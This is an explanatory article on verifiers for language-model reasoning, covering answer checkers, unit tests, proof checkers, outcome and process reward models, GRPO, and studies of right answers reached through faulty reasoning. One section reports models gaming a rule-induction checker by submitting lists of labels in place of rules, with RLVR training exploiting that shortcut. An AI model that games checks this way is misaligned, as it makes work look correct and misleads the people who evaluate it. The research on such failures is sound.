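# Limits of verifiers for language-model reasoning: narrow domains, false positives and process supervision

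## What does a verifier of reasoning check?

In research on language models, a verifier is a program or model that judges whether another model's answer or reasoning is correct. The model being judged is called the policy. Given a mathematics problem, a policy typically writes reasoning steps and then a final answer. Asked to simplify 16/64, it might write: (1) 16 divides both 16 and 64; (2) 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4; (3) so the fraction equals 1/4. Its final answer is 1/4. The verifier then accepts or rejects the solution, or gives it a score.

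Developers use those verdicts to select good solutions and train better policies, so a verifier's errors affect both. But some verifiers never check steps (1) to (3), and whether a verdict is an error depends on what the verifier was meant to check.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, the one the problem set's creators treat as correct. It does not check the reasoning steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists string rules, numeric tolerances and symbolic algebra among the methods of comparison. A crude checker will reject 0.25 when the reference answer is 1/4.

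For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the policy's program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The tests don't examine the code itself or check its behaviour on any other input.

A formal proof checker checks the argument itself. The policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker tests whether every inference follows the rules of the logic and whether the conclusion matches a formal statement of the theorem. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. Lean also can't check most reasoning, because most reasoning isn't written in it.

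Answer checkers, tests and proof checkers all need something to compare against, but a trained model can score a solution without it. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a problem and a complete solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is right. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a training method in which developers sample solutions from a policy, mark each by comparing its final answer with the reference answer, and fit the model to those marks. On a new problem, the ORM has no reference answer, so its score depends on whatever patterns separated right-answer solutions from wrong-answer ones in its training data.

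A process reward model (PRM), or step verifier, reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs the probability that the latest step is correct. It is trained on labels for individual steps, supplied by human annotators or an automatic substitute. The step scores are then combined into one score for the solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, take the minimum. Ten steps at 0.95 each score about 0.60 by the product and 0.95 by the minimum, so the choice matters for long solutions. With either method, the PRM is still predicting whether steps are correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts it on this ground with programmatic checks on each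 step. The paper argues that a PRM makes gaming possible again at the step level, which program-based rewards were supposed to prevent.

ORMs and PRMs can each be discriminative or generative. A discriminative verifier outputs only a score. A generative verifier writes out its checking before giving a verdict, and its score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on a word problem about a man who drops a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off for the pair. The proposed solution overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, and reported a saving of $42 instead of $34. A discriminative verifier scored it 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the price of the bundle, found the mistake and scored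 the solution 0.0015, averaged over many written checks. The researchers chose this example to make their point, but it does show how writing out the checking can help a verifier catch an error.

Finally, rubric judges assess work with no single right answer, such as medical advice or an essay. A rubric is a list of criteria, and the judge is a language model that checks the response against each one. Unlike an answer checker, a rubric judge can apply every criterion accurately and still misjudge the response, because the criteria may miss what makes it good.

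### What verifiers are for

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N solutions to one problem and the user gets the one the verifier scores highest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) used N = 100. The verifier is usually a learned model, since anyone who had the reference answer wouldn't need to choose among solutions.

A verifier can also guide a solution while the policy is writing it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had the policy propose 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one that a process reward model (PRM) scored highest, and continued until the solution gave a final answer or reached 15 steps. They used this method to generate training solutions. On test problems, choosing step by step gave a final-answer error one or two percentage points higher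 than choosing among complete solutions.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, uses the verifier's verdicts to train the policy. Earlier methods rewarded the policy with the score of a model that had learned human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function. In the common setup, the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, and the verifier is an answer check in mathematics or, as *DéjàQ* (2026) notes, a test suite in code. Training then makes the policy write more of whatever earned the reward.

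How they change it depends on the update rule. A very common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of G solutions to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward r. GRPO then asks how each solution did compared with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage A more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The full objective also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises divergence from a reference copy. Suppose the verifier accepts two solutions out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts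 all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards provide no training signal.

When GRPO rewards only the outcome, it applies the same advantage to every word of a solution, so a wrong step in an accepted solution is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which a PRM rewards each step and the advantage at any point is the sum of the normalised rewards still to come. A bad step can then count against a solution even when the final answer is right, if the PRM gives that step a low reward.

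### A right answer or a valid argument

Now suppose the policy instead simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6 in the numerator with the 6 in the denominator, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, since cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4 when the correct value is 1/2. Among proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators, the method works only for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, apart from trivial cases such as cancelling zeros.

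An answer checker that compares 1/4 with 1/4 is working correctly when it accepts, even if the argument behind the answer is invalid. That acceptance is a true positive if the target is a correct final answer, but a false positive if the target is a valid argument. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that designers usually intend the reward to track the final answer, and that this is already a choice.

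People can also miss an invalid step that gives the right answer. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from Haim Shapira, who was solving a probability problem in front of a class of engineering students. Shapira reached 16/64 at the end and cancelled the 6s to get 1/4. No student said anything for more than a minute and a half.

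The other verifiers would judge this solution differently, depending on what they compare. An ORM's training data would include it as a correct example. A program that reduces fractions by deleting shared digits would pass a test suite made up of those four fractions where the method works. Lean has no rule for deleting digits, so it would reject the step, even though 16/64 = 1/4 is true and easy to prove formally. A PRM should reject the step too, but whether it does depends partly on whether its builders trained it to judge the step or to predict the result. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction between PRMs and value models. A value model estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer from the current step, so a good one should score the bogus step highly, because a policy that has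 just cancelled its way to 1/4 is about to give the right answer.

Validity is also harder to judge than whether an answer matches. Uesato and colleagues show a solution to a problem about Tyrion, who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. The policy multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, writes that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplies by 2 and answers 12. The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but the quoted sentence makes no sense, and the researchers class the reasoning as incorrect. A more lenient reader might consider it a wording error.

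### Measuring the errors

The table sorts 100 invented solutions by what is true of them and by what some verifier decided.

| Solutions | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid argument | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Right answer, faulty argument | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| All | 62 | 38 | 100 |

If a solution counts as correct whenever its answer is right, the share of correct solutions, p, is 60 in 100. The false-positive rate α is the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, 8/40 = 0.20. The false-negative rate β is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, 6/60 = 0.10. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, 54/62 = 0.87. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, is 1 − α − β, here 0.70. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate, whatever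 that rate is.

If the target is a valid argument, the ten solutions in the middle row count as incorrect. The verifier's verdicts stay the same, but α is now 17/50 = 0.34, β is 5/50 = 0.10, precision falls to 45/62 = 0.73 and J falls to 0.56. An error rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the target it was measured against.

Precision also depends on how difficult the problems are, even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. If α is still 0.20 and β is still 0.10 for right answers, but the policy solves only 10 problems in 100, the verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct solutions and 18 of the 90 incorrect ones, so two thirds of what it accepts is wrong. J is still 0.70, which is one reason to prefer it for comparing verifiers. J also scales the learning signal in training when errors are random. Precision matters more to someone who has to act on an accepted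 answer.

### Outcome and process supervision

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI started this line of work in 2021 with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier on the labels. The verifier improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have. They also noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are therefore labelled correct in the training data. A year later, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the same problems to compare process supervision (feedback on each step) with outcome supervision (feedback on the final answer). Final answers were about equally accurate under both, but process supervision produced much sounder reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with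 a stronger model, about 800,000 human step labels, and a much harder problem set called MATH. In that study, process supervision also gave clearly better final answers.

In the DeepMind study, the most process-based policy learned to imitate human-written solutions, while the most outcome-based one trained on its own samples that reached the right answer. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the process-based policy got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the outcome-based policy 23.5%. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the process-based policy's and 19.8% of the outcome-based policy's. When an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) picked the solutions, those shares fell to 4.4% and 12.4%. The step figures are noisy because they come from only 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if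 both annotators must find an error and 31.7% if one is enough.

Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that their ORM, which was trained only on final-answer labels, agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to arithmetic, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the effect into a training method that rewards a verifier only for predicting outcomes correctly, which also improves its step checking.

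Lightman and colleagues kept the policy fixed and compared verifiers by best-of-N. Their PRM picked a right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing among as many as 1,860 samples per problem. On 234 questions from recent school science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and a simple majority vote 61.3%. Because these large verifiers had quite different training data, the researchers also compared small verifiers trained on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave the best verifier, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then labels from an answer check. The researchers attributed the last result to the answer check marking solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

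Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with DeepMind to the amount of process supervision. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and in the small-scale test a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. That explanation seems plausible, though the base models and problem difficulty differed too. The two studies also scored different things. Lightman and colleagues graded every chosen solution by its final answer, so their percentages measure how well a PRM finds right answers, but not how many of the solutions it chose had valid reasoning.

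## How often does a right answer rest on faulty reasoning?

DeepMind's annotators found wrong steps in 11% to 20% of solutions that reached the right answer to grade-school problems. Researchers have since repeated the count on harder problems and stronger models, and their results depend heavily on what they count as a fault.

### Reading the solutions by hand

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators read solutions with correct final answers step by step. A solution counted as faulty if it skipped essential steps, made a logical or arithmetic error, or misunderstood the problem or a concept. Annotators could ignore small errors that did not affect the answer. Three general-purpose Llama 3 models and three Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics wrote the solutions. The problems came from MATH, AIME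 (an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999) and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

One AIME problem asks for the ratio of two sums over pairs of subsets. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote seven headed steps that described deriving and simplifying a formula without doing either, then gave the right answer, 245. A Qwen model made a subtler error on a problem that asks for the maximum of |a| + |b| + |c| if |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It assumed that the polynomial equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, which gives the right answer, 17, but it never showed that no other polynomial gives a larger sum.

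On AIME, the Llama models had a larger share of right answers that rested on faulty reasoning than the Qwen models did. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower share than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. For the largest Qwen model, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose with the difficulty of the problem set.

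The researchers then sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and used reward models to choose among them or to guide the search. Accuracy rose with more samples whether they graded by answer or by hand, but the gap between the two grades persisted. Extra samples give the policy more chances to reach the right answer through valid or faulty reasoning, and a reward model can only choose among the solutions the policy writes. The researchers also measured pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right answer. Pass@N was far above best-of-N when they graded by answer, but the difference was much smaller when they graded by hand. A better verifier could therefore improve results much less than answer-graded pass@N suggests, because the policy never wrote a valid solution to many of the problems that pass@N counts as solved.

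These are results on older models that write fairly short solutions. The researchers tested no models trained to reason at length.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the faults in right-answer solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained on outcome rewards. Of 131 faults, 34 were steps taken without checking their conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64. A further 21 were what they call miracle steps, where the correct expression simply appeared after a confused derivation. The researchers then made the model answer without any working and looked at its top 64 candidates. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults.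 That fits their suspicion that the model had memorised some answers, though allowing 64 candidates makes this a lenient test.

Stronger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions where all of the small model's right answers had rested on faulty reasoning, annotators found faults in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these questions because they tend to lead to faulty solutions, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems.

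### Twenty-four errors in 154 right answers

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate for recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked in numbered steps through the same 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (15.6%) contained an error.

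The label for each solution was the first step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. Leaving out a derivation or dropping an approach did not count as an error in itself, but a false statement did, even if the solution later corrected it. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 through a structured debate. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

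The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of the solutions that both labelled, and on whether the solution contained any error for 79.3%. When both named a wrong step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% expected by chance. In an earlier pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a neighbouring step also counted. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 errors in solutions with right answers, so the 15.6% could easily be several points off.

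The rate also falls under a narrower definition of faulty reasoning. Eight of the 24 errors were in abandoned attempts or were repaired before the end, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the requested result. Only two solutions, 1.3% of the right answers, lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of them correctly concluded that a mute on a violin's bridge lowers a certain resonance frequency, but it based this on a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) likewise reports that most wrong steps in long reasoning play no part in deriving the final answer.

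Yeadon's rate therefore can't be compared directly with those from Wang's or Mang's annotators. Wang's annotators would have ignored many of the harmless errors that Yeadon's counted, but would have marked down some skipped derivations that Yeadon's let pass. All 24 errors matter to someone who wants to reuse a derivation, but only the two matter to someone who just wants to know whether the answer was properly supported.

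### Checking the argument or checking the answer

Yeadon and colleagues next asked eight language models to act as verifiers and reject any solution with an error. Each model judged the solutions twice, once without the reference answer and once with it. When they provided the reference answer, the researchers told the models that it was known to be correct and warned them that a right answer can follow a false step.

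With the answer, mean balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions rejected and the share of sound ones accepted) rose from 0.637 to 0.796, and Youden's J rose from 0.27 to 0.59. Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the rejection rate rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 right-answer solutions with an error, the rejection rate went from about 52% to 44%. There is no sign of a gain for these solutions, though the drop may be noise, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

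A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 on the same test, better than the average verifier, but it would have accepted all 24. Among solutions with right answers, the verifiers' balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it, where guessing scores 0.5.

Wrong-answer and right-answer solutions might differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment that kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the supplied answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the verifiers that each solution's answer was correct. The rejection rate was 66 percentage points lower than when the verifiers were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given none. In 177 cases, a verifier had located the exact first error when given no answer. The same verifier accepted the solution in 98 of those cases when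 given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

The reverse swap paired each of 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and the prompt called that answer correct. Rejections rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly rejected cases the verifier blamed a step inside the derivation instead of the conclusion. The verifiers were therefore reporting errors in sound steps, which goes beyond reasonable trust in the supplied answer. The verifiers that did best without a reference answer were as vulnerable to a false one as the rest. Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it saw no reference answer, but only 19% when it saw a false reference answer that matched the solution's.

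Reference answers are also sometimes wrong when no experimenter has altered them. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged the official answer wrong or unphysical in 16. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,530 solutions to college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and had 18 experts label both the answer and the derivation. They illustrate the problem with a solution that uses the formula for circumference to find the area of a circle of radius 2. Its answer, 4π, is right because 2πr and πr² are equal when r = 2.

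The researchers report that 16.98% of responses had a right answer and a flawed derivation. This is a share of all responses, so it can't be compared directly with Yeadon's similar figure, which is a share of right answers. It was also probably affected by how the solutions were selected. To make the benchmark hard, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge each solution eight times, and kept only those on which its verdicts split. The percentage seems to have been calculated after this filtering, because the scores reported for the flawed subset are all consistent with a total of 429 solutions, which is 17% of the filtered benchmark.

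Verifiers designed to compare answers did worst on the subset of solutions with right answers but flawed derivations. CompassVerifier-32B rejected 4.7% of these, a false-positive rate of 0.95, although it judged final answers correctly 88.7% of the time across the benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 45.9%, but that score is hard to interpret because the benchmark contains only solutions on which that model's verdicts had already varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the whole benchmark, judging both answer and derivation correctly 88.6% of the time.

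### A rule or a list of labels

Sometimes the requested answer is itself a piece of reasoning, and a checker that tests only its results can accept an answer that contains no reasoning. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual checker runs the submitted rule and compares the labels it predicts with the true ones. It therefore also accepts a list that only states each train's label, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

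To tell lists from rules, the researchers renamed every train and car, left colours and other attributes unchanged, and ran the same submission again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that names train 0 fails. The table gives results for the 250 hardest tasks. Its last column is the sum of the previous two, which is what a checker that tested only the labels would have reported.

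| Model | Found a rule | Passed with a shortcut | Accepted by a label checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | about 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | about 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | about 77% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The label checker would have ranked the three GPT-5 models in exactly the wrong order. Some submissions were also written as rules but listed particular cars instead of describing them. GPT-5 Mini took more shortcuts when given more computation at answering time. Its total over all 1,000 tasks rose from none at low effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

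Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because they found none in models trained without it. The comparison between models is limited evidence for this, since OpenAI does not publish its training methods and several RLVR-trained models also took no shortcuts. Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the label checker and the other by the check with renamed objects. In the first run, the two checks agreed until around step 250. After that, the label reward kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The list is therefore a false positive that training can exploit, at least for this kind of puzzle and this model size.

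### Does rewarding right answers improve the reasoning?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding a model only for right answers still favours valid reasoning. The proof covers a simplified form of GRPO with large groups and mainly assumes that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does.

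Take valid reasoning as the target and a perfect answer check as the verifier. Then 1 − β is the chance that a valid solution has the right answer, α is the chance that an invalid one does, and the assumption is that J = 1 − α − β is above zero. If a share p of the solutions is valid, the mean reward is μ = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α. GRPO's formula then gives the average advantages, with σ again the standard deviation of the rewards:

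$$E[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-p)J}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{invalid}] = -\frac{pJ}{\sigma}$$

The advantage is positive for valid reasoning and negative for invalid reasoning, so on average an update makes valid reasoning more likely.

However, the average advantage for invalid solutions can be negative even when some of them are rewarded as much as valid ones. Suppose that of 100 solutions, 50 are valid with right answers, 10 are invalid with right answers and 40 are invalid with wrong answers. J is then 0.8, and the average advantage is +0.82 for valid solutions and −0.82 for invalid ones. But each of the 10 invalid solutions with a right answer also gets +0.82. The average for invalid solutions is negative only because the 40 with wrong answers get −1.22 each. A group in which every answer is right gives no training signal, so any faulty reasoning in it goes uncorrected.

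In the training run that Wen and colleagues analysed, the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose steadily throughout. But after 180 steps, a substantial fraction of the policy's solutions still contained flawed reasoning, even though it was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time. The researchers also accept that their assumption can fail when a model has learned a wrong habit that happens to give right answers.

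Their main evidence is a comparison of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. When only final answers are graded, the base model catches up as the number of samples grows. When a problem counts as solved only if some sample has both a right answer and valid reasoning, the RLVR-trained model stays ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every sample count. The 2025 result is more persuasive because that exam came out after the base model's training data cutoff. The benefit is less clear on two easier mathematics sets and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

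An 8-billion-parameter model judged whether the reasoning was valid. The researchers ran it several times per solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but the judging is still the study's weak point, given how often Yeadon's verifiers missed errors behind right answers. The trained model's lead could survive if the judge missed errors equally often in both models' solutions, but some of the lead might not be real if training mostly made the solutions read more smoothly. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) gives some reason for that worry. It reports that RLVR made steps on grade-school problems more consistent with each other, and warns that this does not make the whole argument valid.

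In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its final answer and whether the reasoning alone is enough to determine that answer. For the first test, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how far the probability of the final answer differed from its value after the full text. For the second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and checked whether another model reached the same answer from the remaining text alone as it did when it could also see the question. Across 40 puzzle-like tasks, RLVR improved a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy, but the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer without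 reasoning worked about as well.

Neither measure tests validity, and a model that can solve a puzzle without writing anything down has little need for a careful written argument. So Yu and colleagues do not refute Wen's result for hard mathematics, where the trained policy probably does reason better on average, but they show that the improvement can't be assumed on other tasks. They also found that a small amount of training on good worked solutions before RLVR raised both measures substantially.

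Rewarding sound reasoning along with right answers helps too. Wang, Guo and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B reward only solutions with a right answer and a sound derivation. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 47.1% over seven benchmarks, against 43.2% with a reward for the answer alone. Its score on one benchmark, SuperGPQA, fell by almost ten points, and all these scores measure only final answers. Mang and colleagues measured the reasoning as well. Their reward, based on a rubric written for each problem, cut miracle steps by 71%. With 1,024 samples, the share of AIME 2024 problems for which the policy found at least one valid solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, though grading by answer alone still gave a figure 21 points higher. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also reports the most valid reasoning from a reward weighted 90% towards steps and 10% towards the answer,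 but on only 45 questions.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* shows that outcome rewards can also train a verifier to check steps. With 3,200 training examples, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, from 60.3 to 85.2. According to the paper's analysis, outcome rewards should teach step-checking when the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. Right answers reached through faulty steps weaken that link. Gains were smaller on tasks where a model uses tools over many turns. Results also depended on the starting model. As training continued, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became better at judging outcomes, but its step-checking score peaked early and then fell.

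## What errors do answer checkers, tests and proof checkers make?

Verifiers make mistakes even when they only have to judge whether the finished output is right, not the reasoning behind it. Programs that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting right ones, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that which error is more common depends on what a checker compares and who built it, so both tendencies have exceptions.

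### Right answers in an unexpected form

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) tested three rule-based answer checkers that developers use in RLVR. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, had language models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference answer. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

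The table gives each checker's recall (1 − β), the share of correct answers it accepts. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters generated the answers.

| Checker | Recall in mathematics, range over four sets | Average | Recall in general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

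The rule checkers' precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science, so an answer that passes one of them is almost certainly right. Huang and colleagues' headline figure is that rule checkers reject 14% of correct answers, but this is the average for Verl, which mostly matches strings. The other two checkers parse mathematical notation and reject 7% or 8% of correct answers.

In one problem, the checker rejected a correct count of the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross inside it. The reference answer was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners, and the policy wrote the equivalent n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Another rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Programmers can add a rule for each case, but each new subject has its own units, names and phrasing, which probably explains the low recall in science.

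Recall was also lower for the stronger policies. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to those problems are more difficult to match. A checker's β can therefore get worse as the policy improves, even if the checker doesn't change.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. That percentage is not β, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected. In the invented table of 100 solutions at the start, β was 0.10, but 6 of the 38 rejected solutions (16%) had the right answer.

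### How settings change the verdict

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how a checker's configuration affects how often it rejects correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to judge the cases by hand. Four checkers accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The two lowest figures come from the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings.

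Most models write mathematics in LaTeX, where the reference answer for ½ might be `\frac{1}{2}`. A policy might instead write `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction in a larger size. Math-Verify accepts this answer when set to read LaTeX, but not when set to read plain expressions. Both settings reject `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of all the pairs of equivalent answers.

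Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. Stripping a full stop is much easier than writing better algebra software, so these failures should be relatively easy to fix.

These percentages don't estimate β in ordinary use, because policies don't produce Xin's variants at equal rates. The ranking is also a little uneven, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it was designed to handle. For example, the `\dfrac` case doesn't count against the plain-expression setting. Still, two papers can report different accuracies for the same policy because their checkers had different settings.

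One of Xin's four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It compares strings, then numbers, then algebraic forms, and its numerical test accepts an answer a when it is close enough to the reference a*:

$$\frac{|a - a^*|}{|a^*|} \le 10^{-4}$$

That tolerance makes sense for measured quantities, but not for a problem that asks for an exact count. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. For example, it would accept 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. So a rule-based checker can also produce false positives if its rule is too loose.

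### Asking a model about the rejected answers

A language model can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without a special rule. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which the rule checker goes first and a model judges only the answers that the rules reject. Write α₁ and β₁ for the rule checker's error rates, and α₂ and β₂ for the model's error rates on the rejected answers. The hybrid's rates are then

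$$\alpha = \alpha_1 + (1-\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2, \qquad \beta = \beta_1\,\beta_2$$

In the hybrid, the model can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so adding it can only lower β, the rate at which correct answers are rejected, and can only raise α, the rate at which wrong answers are accepted.

Using Math-Verify together with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model raised average recall in mathematics from 0.93 to 0.96 and lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.98. Precision fell further on the hardest set, where the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

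In training, the hybrid verifier's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each verifier and compared the best checkpoints on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. In general science, where the rules reject more than half of the correct answers, a hybrid that used a specially trained verifier raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.4 to 45.0.

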